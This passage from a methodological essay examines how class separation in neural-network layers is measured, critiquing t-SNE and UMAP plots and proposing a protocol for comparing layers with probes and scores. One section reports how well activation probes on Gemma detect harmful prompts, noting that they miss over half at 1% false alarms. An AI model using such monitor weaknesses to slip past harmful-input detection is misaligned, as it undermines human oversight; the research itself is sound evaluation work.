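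The choice of token also affects the layer at which classes seem to emerge. In this study, probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose with depth. All the prompts ended with the same words, so information about the problem had to reach the last token from earlier tokens before a probe could use it. For the same reason, accuracy on the vector of BERT's sentence marker was exactly 50% at layer 0 in the study of ambiguity and complexity. A late rise in accuracy may therefore show when information reaches the chosen token, even if other tokens contained it earlier.

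### A mixed plot over a working probe

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, offer a partial defence of probes for harmful inputs. They used 13 benchmarks and always tested the probe on one it was not trained on. They also followed the user's message with a short instruction for the model to classify it, and read the activation vector at the end of this instruction.

For Gemma-4-12B, a t-SNE plot was compared with the probe's results at the same position. The AUROC and detection figures in the table are averages over the nine benchmarks that contain harmful prompts.

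| | No added instruction | Instruction to classify as malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE plot | classes mixed | classes separated |
| Linear probe, AUROC on unseen benchmarks | 0.917 | 0.949 |
| Harmful prompts detected with 1% false alarms | 18% | 42% |
| Direction between class means, AUROC on an unseen source | 0.74 | about 0.93 |

Even without the instruction, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.917, and between 0.83 and 0.98 on each unseen benchmark. The plots alone would suggest that the instruction created this distinction.

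The last row may explain why the plot changed so much more than the probe's AUROC. The directions in which different kinds of attack differed from harmless prompts were nearly perpendicular to one another without the instruction and almost parallel with it. A trained probe can combine several directions into one useful boundary, but a difference of means does this poorly, and neighbour distances may not reflect that boundary at all. David and Fomin call the t-SNE plot illustrative and base their claim on the AUROC of the direction between means.

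Their results are much better than those of Wang and colleagues, partly because they trained their probes on many more datasets. The measures also differ. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless prompts score around 0, harmful training prompts score around 10, and the threshold is 5. If new harmful prompts all score around 4, the probe misses them all, but its AUROC can still be close to 1.

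At a detection threshold that allows 1% false alarms, however, the Gemma probe missed more than half of the harmful prompts even with the added instruction. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. An instruction to sort messages into classes named only "A" and "B" improved the AUROC about as much as one that mentioned malicious inputs.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) presents t-SNE plots of the same problems in several languages. In Llama-3-8B, the languages form clusters in the early and late layers and mix in the middle ones, and the paper suggests that the middle layers abstract away from linguistic form. The mixing does suggest that language has less influence on which points are neighbours in those layers, but a linear probe might still identify the language easily. The evidence that the middle layers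 represent meaning shared across languages would be stronger if a problem's nearest neighbours were its own translations, which one can count without a plot.

A two-dimensional LDA plot can also fail to show that classes are linearly separable. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) plotted the activations of OLMo-2 models for eight tasks, using many rewordings of the instructions. The tasks formed well-defined clusters on a two-dimensional LDA plot but were not linearly separable there, although hyperplanes did separate them in the full space. LDA can provide up to seven directions for eight classes, and a two-dimensional plot shows only two of them.

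*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) observes that linear probes are surprisingly effective across many settings and proposes a theory that attributes this to the architecture of language models. But the work on OLMo-2 shows that a linearly separable representation can have non-linear effects. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues inserted instruction vectors into two layers at once, the correct answer's rank often improved by more than the sum of the improvements from each layer alone. Testing one layer at a time can therefore make a layer look unimportant when its effect depends on another layer.

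## How analysts use and read such plots

In most of the experiments above, researchers checked plots against probes or data with known structure, but in ordinary research analysts often rely on the plot alone. Surveys of published papers show that this practice is common, and biologists have argued at length about whether such plots can be trusted at all.

### Plots as confirmation in four sciences

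Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, looked at fields outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. They found 21,249 papers from 2013 to 2023 that cite a method for reducing data to fewer dimensions, most often t-SNE, PCA or UMAP. They then read 71 papers closely: 20 in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics. Many of these papers drew several kinds of conclusion from their plots:

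| What the paper described | Papers (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Several clusters, for example how they differ | 46 |
| The meaning of regions or axes | 34 |
| A match with another variable, often shown by colour | 29 |
| One cluster | 23 |
| One point | 9 |
| Several individual points | 8 |
| Outliers | 5 |

In the survey, researchers most often used such plots to confirm a grouping they already knew. They coloured the points by group and took visible separation as evidence that their measurements could distinguish the groups. Cashman and colleagues classified 12 of the 20 chemistry papers as doing only this, and three more as confirming a known grouping before exploring further. Statisticians usually recommend such plots for exploration instead, where a plot suggests an idea and the analyst tests it by other means.

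In one physics paper, researchers analysed 41 honey samples with an electronic "tongue" and took clusters on a PCA plot as confirmation that the device could identify which flower the honey came from. An analyst who colours a layer's activations by class and looks for clusters reasons the same way. Cashman and colleagues object that the plot loses information, and suggest training a classifier on all the dimensions instead.

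They also found several recurring mistakes:

- comparing distances between clusters on plots that do not preserve them
- reading meaning into the axes of t-SNE and UMAP plots, or dividing a plot into quadrants
- using PCA to identify clusters, which t-SNE and UMAP do better
- running statistical tests, such as t-tests, on the reduced coordinates
- leaving out settings such as the perplexity.

Most of the 71 papers used PCA, whose axes do have a meaning, so the survey is only indirect evidence about how people read t-SNE plots.

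### What counts as misuse

t-SNE is more common in visual analytics, the study of interactive graphics for exploring data. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers from this field. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, and 44% of the papers gave no specific reason for their choice of method.

The review judges each paper by whether its method suits its task. It rates t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. For distances, cluster density and class separability, it rates PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), which is designed to reproduce the original distances on the plot, as more suitable. By this standard, using t-SNE to judge how well a layer separates classes is misuse, because t-SNE exaggerates the separation. Misuse remained common in papers published after well-known guides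 to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019).

These ratings are too simple to rely on in individual cases. A PCA plot can fail to show a perfect flat boundary, as it did for the two parallel lines. t-SNE can be a poor choice for finding outliers, as it was for the fraudulent financial records.

The review therefore counts mismatches between method and task, which do not always lead to wrong conclusions. Even a suitable plot can mislead, so checking a particular plot requires comparing it with the data behind it. Neither survey focused on plots of neural-network layers, and one researcher, Hyeon Jeon, worked on both, so their agreement about misuse is not fully independent.

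### The elephant in single-cell biology

Biologists have made this comparison in most detail for single-cell data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. They routinely plot the cells with t-SNE or UMAP and colour them by type. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data, and that the resulting plots are counter-productive for exploration.

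Part of the problem is geometric, because a flat plot cannot keep four equally distant cell types equally far apart, as with the four clusters on a tetrahedron. Chari and Pachter also measured how much the plots change each cell's nearest neighbours and the ranking of cell types by their distance from one another.

In one test, Chari and Pachter used a neural network called Picasso, which arranges cells in any chosen shape, such as an elephant or a flower, while trying to preserve the distances between them. On three datasets, they compared the distances between cell types and the spread within each type in the plots with those in the original data. By these measures, the Picasso plots were about as faithful as t-SNE and UMAP plots.

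Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that these measures were inadequate. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but they found that both methods preserved neighbourhoods and classes much better than the elephant-shaped plot did. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP plots can provide biologically relevant information.

Both sets of measurements can be right. Suppose four compact cell types, A, B, C and D, lie along a line at 0, 10, 30 and 70, and a t-SNE plot puts them at the corners of a square, with A opposite B and C opposite D. The two closest types, A and B, are then as far apart as any pair on the plot. The correlation between the original and plotted distances is about −0.45, so types that are farther apart in the data tend to be closer together on the plot. Yet every cell is surrounded by cells of its own type, so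 a nearest-neighbour classifier would classify every cell correctly.

Measures based on the average distances between cell types and the spread within each type cannot detect whether a plot has scrambled the cells within a type. If someone shuffled the cells of each type among that type's positions on the plot, these measures would stay the same, even though each cell's neighbours would now be random members of its type.

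Even a count of preserved neighbours can be used to argue that a plot is distorted or that it is faithful. Suppose a plot of 10,000 cells keeps three of each cell's ten nearest neighbours. Losing 70% of them is a large distortion, but a random arrangement would keep only about 0.01 of the ten on average, so the plot does about 300 times better than chance. If the seven false neighbours are the same type as the cell, the plot also preserves the classes perfectly.

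The elephant is therefore good evidence against reading distances from these plots, but not against using them to see which cells are neighbours. The same holds for the classes in a network layer.

### Where the 2025 review comes down

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, reaches a similar conclusion. It compared several methods on four datasets, measuring the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that a plot preserved and the correlation between distances in the data and on the plot. t-SNE preserved the most neighbours, while PCA and MDS had the highest distance correlations.

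The reviewers are not neutral. Dmitry Kobak also co-wrote the reply to Chari and Pachter, and Leland McInnes helped create UMAP. Even so, the review reports clear failures of both t-SNE and UMAP. On cells from lab-grown brain tissue, both methods emphasised separate clusters and did not show the cells' continuous development. On human genomes, they can place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one population's cluster instead of between two.

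Distance-preserving methods can also mislead, as the genome data show. MDS produced a disc with the populations only weakly separated, because other sources of variation dominated the distances. The first two principal components captured only 5.8% of the variance. An analyst who followed Jeon and colleagues' advice to judge class separability with MDS could have underestimated how distinct the populations were.

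The review recommends two-dimensional plots for exploration and communication, but advises against using them as input for classification or clustering. It also advises analysts to test any hypothesis separately and not to base definitive claims about the data on a plot. Under this advice, an LDA score on t-SNE coordinates can describe the plot, but analysts need to test claims about the layer on the layer's own activations.

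A study of a neural network that decodes radio signals gives a practical reason for this caution. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) tried reducing activations with UMAP before clustering them. With some settings, nearly every input then belonged to a cluster, but the results varied erratically from layer to layer, so the researchers dropped this step. They still used UMAP to view the data, and its plots showed a continuous path ordered by signal quality, which matched how conventional receivers work.

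### Showing many embeddings instead of one

An analyst can also check whether a pattern persists across repeated runs. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with default settings on 31 datasets, 1,000 times on datasets with fewer than 100,000 points and 100 or 10 times on larger ones. They aligned the plots as closely as possible and took each point's median position.

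Stability varied widely between datasets. On one artificial dataset of circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, and the median plot recovered the clusters in the original data. On points drawn from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, the runs were almost identical, but all of them showed dense and sparse areas that reflected only noise.

Agreement between runs is weak evidence that a pattern is real, because each run uses the same points and an accidental clump in the sample can reappear every time. To test for this, Nylund and colleagues added random noise to the data or used a different subset of points for each run. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced false patterns with little effect on most quality measures. With more noise, the plots preserved neighbours less well but often had a better large-scale layout.

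They also tried five ways of displaying the variation:

| Display | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Median positions, coloured by movement | how much each point moves | where it moves |
| Several runs side by side | changes in clusters and overall shape | movement of individual points |
| An ellipse around each point | unstable points and clusters | the route between positions |
| Lines joining a point's positions in successive runs | how unstable points move | one agreed position |
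| A density map of all runs | areas that are consistently full | individual points |

Nylund and colleagues did not test whether these displays help readers and left that to future work. The answer may well differ between readers. In a small user study in *A General Framework for Comparing Embedding Visualizations Across Class-Label Hierarchies*, people who worked with single-cell data immediately looked for differences in group size between two plots, while machine-learning researchers found a display of those differences unfamiliar and were unsure what to conclude from it.

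The ensemble experiments used only UMAP, so the amount of variation may differ for t-SNE. The median plots were comparable to individual runs on most quality measures, but not on neighbourhood hit. For a study of class separation, scoring each run and reporting the spread is therefore safer than scoring only the median plot.

### Choosing the best-looking plot

Repeated runs are misleading if the analyst shows only the best one. When Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use t-SNE or UMAP, eight said they had adjusted the settings by hand to get attractive or easily interpreted plots with well-separated clusters. Four said they did this without understanding what the settings do.

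t-SNE does not use class labels, but an analyst who picks the plot with the clearest colours does. The exclusive-or example shows how much this can matter. With the islands placed at random on the corners of a square, LDA's accuracy of either 100% or 50% averages 83%. An analyst who tries five seeds (starting numbers for the random positions) and keeps the best plot will get 100% in 99.6% of cases. The data are the same throughout.

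Choosing the best-scoring of many t-SNE runs can produce apparent separation even when the labels are random. With 200 points in two equal classes, cross-validated accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 percentage points. If the scores from different runs were independent, the best of 20 would average about 57%, and the best of 100 about 59%. Runs on the same data give points mostly the same neighbours, so the real increase is usually smaller. But choosing the best run can still create a false difference between two layers if the analyst tries many settings for one and only a few for the other.

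It is hard to tell from a published t-SNE plot whether it was picked from several. Linne, Uemura and colleagues (2025), in *PhotonIDs*, trained a network to distinguish photons from a detector's false clicks, using four sets of inputs. They made a t-SNE plot of the last hidden layer for each set and calculated each plot's silhouette score. The scores were about 0 for two sets and about 0.35 for the other two. The text describes a single perplexity and seed, but according to the caption the scores are the best from a small grid of settings.

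In this case, selection probably did not affect the ranking, because the network's test accuracy was 57% to 58% with the first two sets and 98% to 99% with the others. These results do not support Linne and colleagues' conclusion that the four basic measurements in the first set contain little information about the class. By the paper's own formula, the extra values that raised accuracy from 57% to 99% are the same four measurements, shifted and rescaled, so they cannot add information. The improvement must come from how the researchers prepared the data or trained the network.

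Analysts can also choose the plotting method that makes their results look best. *scArchon*, a benchmark of tools that predict how cells respond to a treatment, notes that the tools' original papers used different kinds of plot, some of which suggest a better match between predicted and real cells than others. The benchmark therefore presents PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots for every tool.

De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting the range of settings tried and whether the results changed. Analysts can also choose settings without looking at the classes, for example by how well a plot preserves neighbours. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a tool that detects distortions in plots and helps analysts choose settings for t-SNE and UMAP.

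An analyst who uses the labels to choose a perplexity can choose it on one set of inputs and report the score on another. This does not work for seeds, because a seed that happens to arrange the clusters conveniently for one set of inputs has no particular advantage on the next. The analyst should instead report the scores from all the runs.

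## Measuring separation in activation space and comparing layers fairly

Analysts can measure separation directly on the activation vectors, which avoids choosing a t-SNE seed and perplexity. Several measures do this, but each captures a different property, and one layer may have a higher raw score than another because of the layers' widths or scales rather than better class separation.

### The generalised discrimination value

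Schilling and colleagues designed the generalised discrimination value (GDV), introduced in *How deep is deep enough?*, for comparing layers of different widths. They first subtract each unit's mean and divide by twice its standard deviation. With D units, the formula is then

GDV = (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes) / √D

The GDV is near 0 for shuffled labels, and lower values mean better separation. If two equally common classes have each shrunk to a point, the GDV is −1. The paper gives −1 as the value for perfect separation in general, but with ten equally common classes the GDV cannot fall below about −0.75. Standardising fixes the total spread of the data, so the largest possible average distance between classes shrinks as the number of classes grows.

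Distances grow with the number of units, and dividing by √D corrects for this. In the paper's test, the GDV hardly changed when extra dimensions repeated existing coordinates. But adding 98 units of pure noise to two units that separate two classes perfectly raises the GDV from −1 to about −0.014, even though the original two units still separate the classes.

In wide layers, the GDV can therefore be close to zero even when a flat boundary separates the classes very well. The first two rows below are the paper's examples. The last is the earlier case of two Gaussian classes in 1,000 dimensions, with the difference between them spread evenly over the units.

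| Two Gaussian classes | GDV | Accuracy of the best flat boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, 7.1 standard deviations apart | −0.72 | 99.98% |
| 2 dimensions, 1.4 standard deviations apart | −0.14 | 76% |
| 1,000 dimensions, 4 standard deviations apart | −0.003 | 97.7% |

The GDV also depends on how a layer distributes information across its units. Schilling and colleagues applied random linear maps to 10,000 artificial datasets with an average GDV of −0.115. The values shifted by up to about 0.1 in either direction, even though such maps almost never change whether classes are linearly separable.

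They then measured test images in networks with 15 fully connected layers:

| Images | Layers before the GDV starts to fall | GDV after the rapid fall |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | about −0.4 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 2 | about −0.3 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 5 | about −0.1 |

The rapid fall took about five layers in each case. On CIFAR-10, networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers followed nearly the same curve, so the shallower networks stopped earlier along it. Training images had a lower GDV than test images at every layer.

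For ResNet-50, the GDV on Caltech-101 photographs stayed nearly flat until the second-to-last layer, while Alain and Bengio's probes on the same architecture improved in almost every block. The two results are not directly comparable because the photographs and classes were different and Alain and Bengio pooled each channel. But one would expect a flat GDV curve if the layers were improving class separation along only a few of many thousands of directions.

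A linear probe measures accuracy at a hidden layer without changing the network's weights. The paper's reason for using the GDV instead of accuracy, that adding a classifier to a hidden layer would distort the network, therefore doesn't apply to probes. The GDV still has the advantage that it needs no training, while a probe's accuracy depends on how the analyst trains it.

### Silhouette scores and nearest neighbours

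The silhouette score can also be computed without a plot. It compares a point's mean distance to its own class with its mean distance to the nearest other class. Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change it. Like the GDV, it is close to zero for the two classes in 1,000 dimensions (0.004). It is also lower when a class forms several clusters. The four exclusive-or clusters from the earlier example score only about 0.2, although nearly every point lies among points of its own class.

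Nearest-neighbour accuracy handles such clusters well. *A geometric approach for accelerating neural networks designed for classification problems* describes a simple version called the separation index:

SI = (number of points whose nearest neighbour has the same label) / (number of points)

This index doesn't measure how far apart the classes are, and it depends on how densely the points fill the space. For the two parallel lines, each 100 units long and one unit apart, the index is about 50% with ten randomly placed points per line, about 89% with 100, and almost 100% with 1,000. An analyst comparing layers therefore needs the same number of points per class in every layer.

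### Class scatter and neural collapse

A further measure compares the scatter within classes to the scatter between them. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, use

D = Tr(S_W S_B⁺)

where S_W is the covariance within classes, S_B is the covariance of the class means, ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower values mean better separation. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) uses the simpler ratio Tr(S_W) / Tr(S_B).

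For the two Gaussian classes in 1,000 dimensions, the first of these ratios is 0.25 and the second is 250. They differ because the first includes only the scatter along the line between the class means, while the second sums the scatter in all 1,000 directions.

The first ratio is closer to what a linear classifier can use, but it is unreliable with few examples. The 250 randomly labelled points from the earlier example, whose class means lie about 4 apart by chance, also give a ratio of about 0.25. One remedy is to use training data to find the direction between the class means, then calculate the ratio along that direction on held-out data.

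In many image classifiers, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation falls steeply in the last hidden layer if training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) calls this neural collapse. Each class's activations shrink towards their mean, and the class means move towards equal distances from their centre and equal angles to one another. With ten classes, the final angle between any two means is about 96 degrees.

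He and Su found that late in training, every layer, including the earlier ones, multiplied the ratio by roughly the same factor. In a 20-layer network trained on clothing images, this factor was 0.818, so the ratio halved about every three and a half layers and ended at about 2% of its starting value. Before training, the ratio could rise with depth.

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, used the same ratio, divided by the number of classes, but found a different pattern. In most of their networks, the ratio fell in the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept improving through the rest of the network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, training did not clearly reduce the ratio. The two studies used different networks and training methods, so the equal steps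 are probably not a general law. Someone who measured only scatter in Parker and colleagues' networks would conclude that the later layers did little, but the angles suggest that those layers kept separating the classes.

Both studies used training images, so their curves may partly reflect memorisation. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks trained with more wrong labels tended to need more layers before the nearest class mean predicted the training labels well. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the last hidden layer of a small digit classifier collapsed first and most, so how far a middle layer has collapsed can depend on when training stopped.

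### The gap between a linear and a nonlinear classifier

An analyst can also fit a linear and a nonlinear classifier to the same activations and subtract their held-out accuracies:

gap = nonlinear accuracy − linear accuracy

A large positive gap means that the layer contains class information that a flat boundary cannot use. In *Data-driven characterisation of variable source light curves with multimodal representation learning*, Madarász, Marton and Audard (2026) calculated this gap for networks that use 64 numbers to describe how the brightness of stars and other objects changes. These numbers are final outputs rather than hidden layers, but the method is the same. They used 14 classes and averaged the accuracies over classes.

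| Network input | Linear | Nonlinear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness over time | 62.6% | 60.4% | −2.2 |
| Strength of each period | 53.8% | 64.3% | +10.5 |
| Both | 76.8% | 77.3% | +0.5 |

Madarász and colleagues take the small gap in the last row as evidence that the classes are nearly linearly separable, and they also call the first row's representation linearly separable. But a linear classifier with 62.6% accuracy does not separate the classes. A small gap shows only that this nonlinear classifier did no better, which also happens when the classes overlap or the nonlinear classifier overfits.

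Zhang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Layer Embedding Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Probability Calibration*, used random forests to score each layer of a network that finds abnormal tissue in liver scans. They had considered nearest neighbours, but the search was too slow for so many image points. They took one score after gathering the activations of neighbouring points and another after the convolution had compressed them. In the early layers, the score rose after the gathering and often fell after the compression.

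The compression cannot add information, so a lower score after it is unsurprising. The score might fall because information was lost or because the remaining information is in a form that is harder for random forests to use. A layer's score can therefore depend on where inside the layer the analyst records the activations.

### Why raw scores from two layers may not be comparable

A probe can do worse in a wider layer just because it has more weights to estimate from the same data, as in the earlier example with 100 to 4,096 units. An analyst can check for this by training the probe on 200, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. If the gap between two layers shrinks steadily as data are added, at least part of the gap came from having more weights to estimate.

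The norm of an activation vector is its length. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if the outputs have length 1 and independent directions, the total has a length of about √L after L layers, or 5.7 after 32 layers. If the outputs all point the same way, the length after 32 layers is 32. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that growth early in training can be close to this second case.

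Norms can grow even faster in real models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites Heimersheim and Turner's finding that norms grow exponentially with depth in several language models, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth by several orders of magnitude. Most of this growth has little effect on the network's next step because, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, models usually rescale the vector before each layer uses it, so its direction matters far more than its length.

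Any score measured in raw distance can rise with depth because activation norms grow, even if separability stays the same. Norms also affect probes that penalize squared weights. If all activations are ten times larger, the same penalty setting has only a hundredth of the effect.

Individual units can cause a similar problem. If 4,095 units have a standard deviation of 1 and one unit has a standard deviation of 100, that unit contributes about 71% of the average squared distance. Standardising each unit prevents this but also magnifies units that carry mostly noise.

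**A fixed number of principal components.** Analysts often keep 50 components before running t-SNE. In a layer with 1,000 units, the share of variance this keeps depends on how quickly the variance falls from one component to the next:

| Variance of component i | Share kept by the first 50 |
|---|---|
| the same for all | 5% |
| proportional to 1/i | 60% |
| proportional to 1/i² | 99% |

Even if the 50 components keep 99% of the variance, they may leave out the direction that separates the classes. Training a second probe on them would show whether they do.

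When probes on two layers both score near 100%, a small difference between their scores may be due to chance. Suppose they get 990 and 995 of the same 1,000 test examples right, with no errors in common. The errors split 10 to 5, and 15 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. Harder examples or fewer training examples can bring both scores further below 100%. Wrong labels may also keep the highest achievable score below 100%. Madarász and colleagues found that another catalogue lists 548 of their 4,098 "cataclysmic variables" as eclipsing binaries, a different class.

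### Could norms produce CLUE's curve?

*CLUE* contains a curve that illustrates the problem with norms. For each attempt at a problem, the method subtracts a language model's activation vector at the start of its reasoning from the one at the end. It averages these differences over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect attempts, and measures the distance between the two averages at each layer:

d = ‖mean of correct attempts − mean of incorrect attempts‖

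This distance, d, rises with depth and typically peaks in the final layers. The paper takes this as a sign that deeper layers separate correct from incorrect reasoning more clearly. But the formula does not divide by the length of the vectors or by their spread. If the vectors in layer 20 were ten times as long as those in layer 10 but otherwise arranged identically, d would be ten times as large, even though the classes would be equally separable in both layers.

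The distance can even rise while separability falls:

| | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the averages | 5 | 20 |
| Standard deviation in every direction | 1 | 10 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 5 | 2 |
| Accuracy of the best flat boundary (Gaussian classes) | 99.4% | 84% |

The distance between class averages could grow with depth even if the labels were shuffled. In a layer with 4,096 units, the averages of two random groups of 10,000 examples lie about 0.9 standard deviations apart, so this distance grows with depth if the standard deviation does.

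Not all norm growth would raise d. If a layer adds the same vector to every attempt, all the norms may grow, but both averages move together and d stays the same. For d to rise beyond the chance level, later layers must enlarge the difference between the classes. It is still unclear whether they enlarge it more than they enlarge the spread.

The paper's PCA plots suggest that the two groups do become more separable with depth, because their overlap disappears, and rescaling a plot would not remove overlap. Changing norms could therefore account for much of the curve, but probably not for everything the paper found. Dividing d by the spread along the same direction, on held-out attempts, would show how much the norms leave unexplained.

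The same issue affects CLUE's classifier, which averages raw distances over all layers. If distances are about 1 in half the layers and about 20 in the rest, the first half contributes less than 5% of the average. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the classifier was 81.1% accurate for Polaris-4B. About 79% of that model's attempts were correct, so always answering "correct" would have done almost as well. The result for Nemotron-1.5B is better evidence, because the classifier was 80.9% accurate when 45% of attempts were correct.

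### A protocol for comparing layers

The following steps address these problems:

1. **Use the same inputs and the same split at every layer.** The test inputs should be new to the network as well as to the probe. Related inputs, such as several attempts at one problem, belong on the same side of the split. For language models, fix the token position too.
2. **Fit all preparation on training data only.** This includes each unit's mean and standard deviation, any principal components, and the strength of regularisation. Choose that strength separately for each layer, by cross-validation within the training data. Record each layer's width, typical norm and share of variance kept.
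3. **Calculate several scores on the test data.** Useful ones are linear and nonlinear accuracy, nearest-neighbour accuracy and the silhouette score. Repeat the probes with different amounts of training data.
4. **Shuffle the labels and repeat everything.** Accuracy should fall to chance level. If it doesn't, something has leaked from the test data. For measures such as centroid distance, the shuffled score is the baseline. A control task can also test for a suspected shortcut, such as word identity.
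5. **Run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network.** The difference between the two is a rough estimate of what training contributed.
6. **Repeat with several seeds and report intervals.** Train the network several times if possible, and calculate the interval for the difference between two layers on the same test examples. With only one trained network, the interval covers the choice of examples but not the luck of training.
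7. **Fix the settings of any t-SNE plot in advance.** Use the same perplexity, starting method and number of points for each layer, report all runs, and add a score for how well the plot preserves neighbours.

An analyst who wants to find the best layer should choose it on validation data and report its score on a separate test set.

*Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* follows several of these steps. The study trained each network five times and ran t-SNE ten times per network. Its statistical tests appear to count the five networks as the independent cases, which is right, because ten plots of one network are not ten networks. It also reports trustworthiness, a common score for neighbour preservation:

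T = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ (r − k)

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of neighbours considered. The sum covers every false neighbour, meaning a point that is among another point's k nearest on the plot but not in the layer. The false neighbour's rank by distance from that other point in the layer is r. A perfect plot scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.5.

A plot can have high trustworthiness even if it preserves none of the true neighbours. With 2,000 points and k = 10, a plot still scores 0.98 if each point's neighbours in the plot are all false but rank around 50th nearest in the layer. The share of true neighbours preserved is therefore worth reporting as well.

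A layer's silhouette score has to be calculated from the layer's own activations, because a plot can have high trustworthiness and a very different silhouette score from the layer. Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets keep the order of every point's neighbours, and therefore the trustworthiness, but have a much lower silhouette score in the full space. The dendrites study is therefore not justified in taking its high trustworthiness as a sign that the silhouette scores of its plots reflect the layers themselves.

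### Three invented layers

Layers A, B and C below are invented. Each has two equally common classes, 10,000 training inputs and 1,000 test inputs.

- **Layer A** has 1,000 units and two Gaussian classes whose means are 4 standard deviations apart.
- **Layer B** has the four exclusive-or clusters, with matching clusters on opposite corners of a square.
- **Layer C** has two overlapping classes along a single line, 3 standard deviations apart, with almost no variation in other directions.

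The embedding accuracies are made up, and the other scores follow approximately from the geometry.

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding accuracy (LDA, one t-SNE run) | 68% | **100%** | 93% |
| Probe accuracy (LDA) | **97%** | 50% | 93% |
| Silhouette score in the full space | 0.004 | 0.2 | **0.57** |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy in the full space | 67% | **100%** | 90% |

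An analyst could call any of the three layers the most separable by choosing the right score. The remaining steps of the protocol help explain the disagreement. Their results are invented too:

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding accuracy over 20 runs | 62% to 73% | 50% in 7 runs, 100% in 13 | 92% to 93% |
| Nonlinear classifier | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Linear probe, shuffled labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
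| Linear probe, untrained network | 95% | 50% | 61% |

Layer B's perfect embedding accuracy depended on the random seed. The nonlinear classifier confirms that layer B contains class information, but a linear detector could not use it. Layer A is the best choice for a linear detector. It leads layer C by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 6.

Comparing each layer with its untrained version changes the conclusion about where training made the classes easier to separate. Layer A's probe accuracy was almost as high before training, so most of it came from the inputs and the network's architecture. In layer C, training raised probe accuracy by 32 points.
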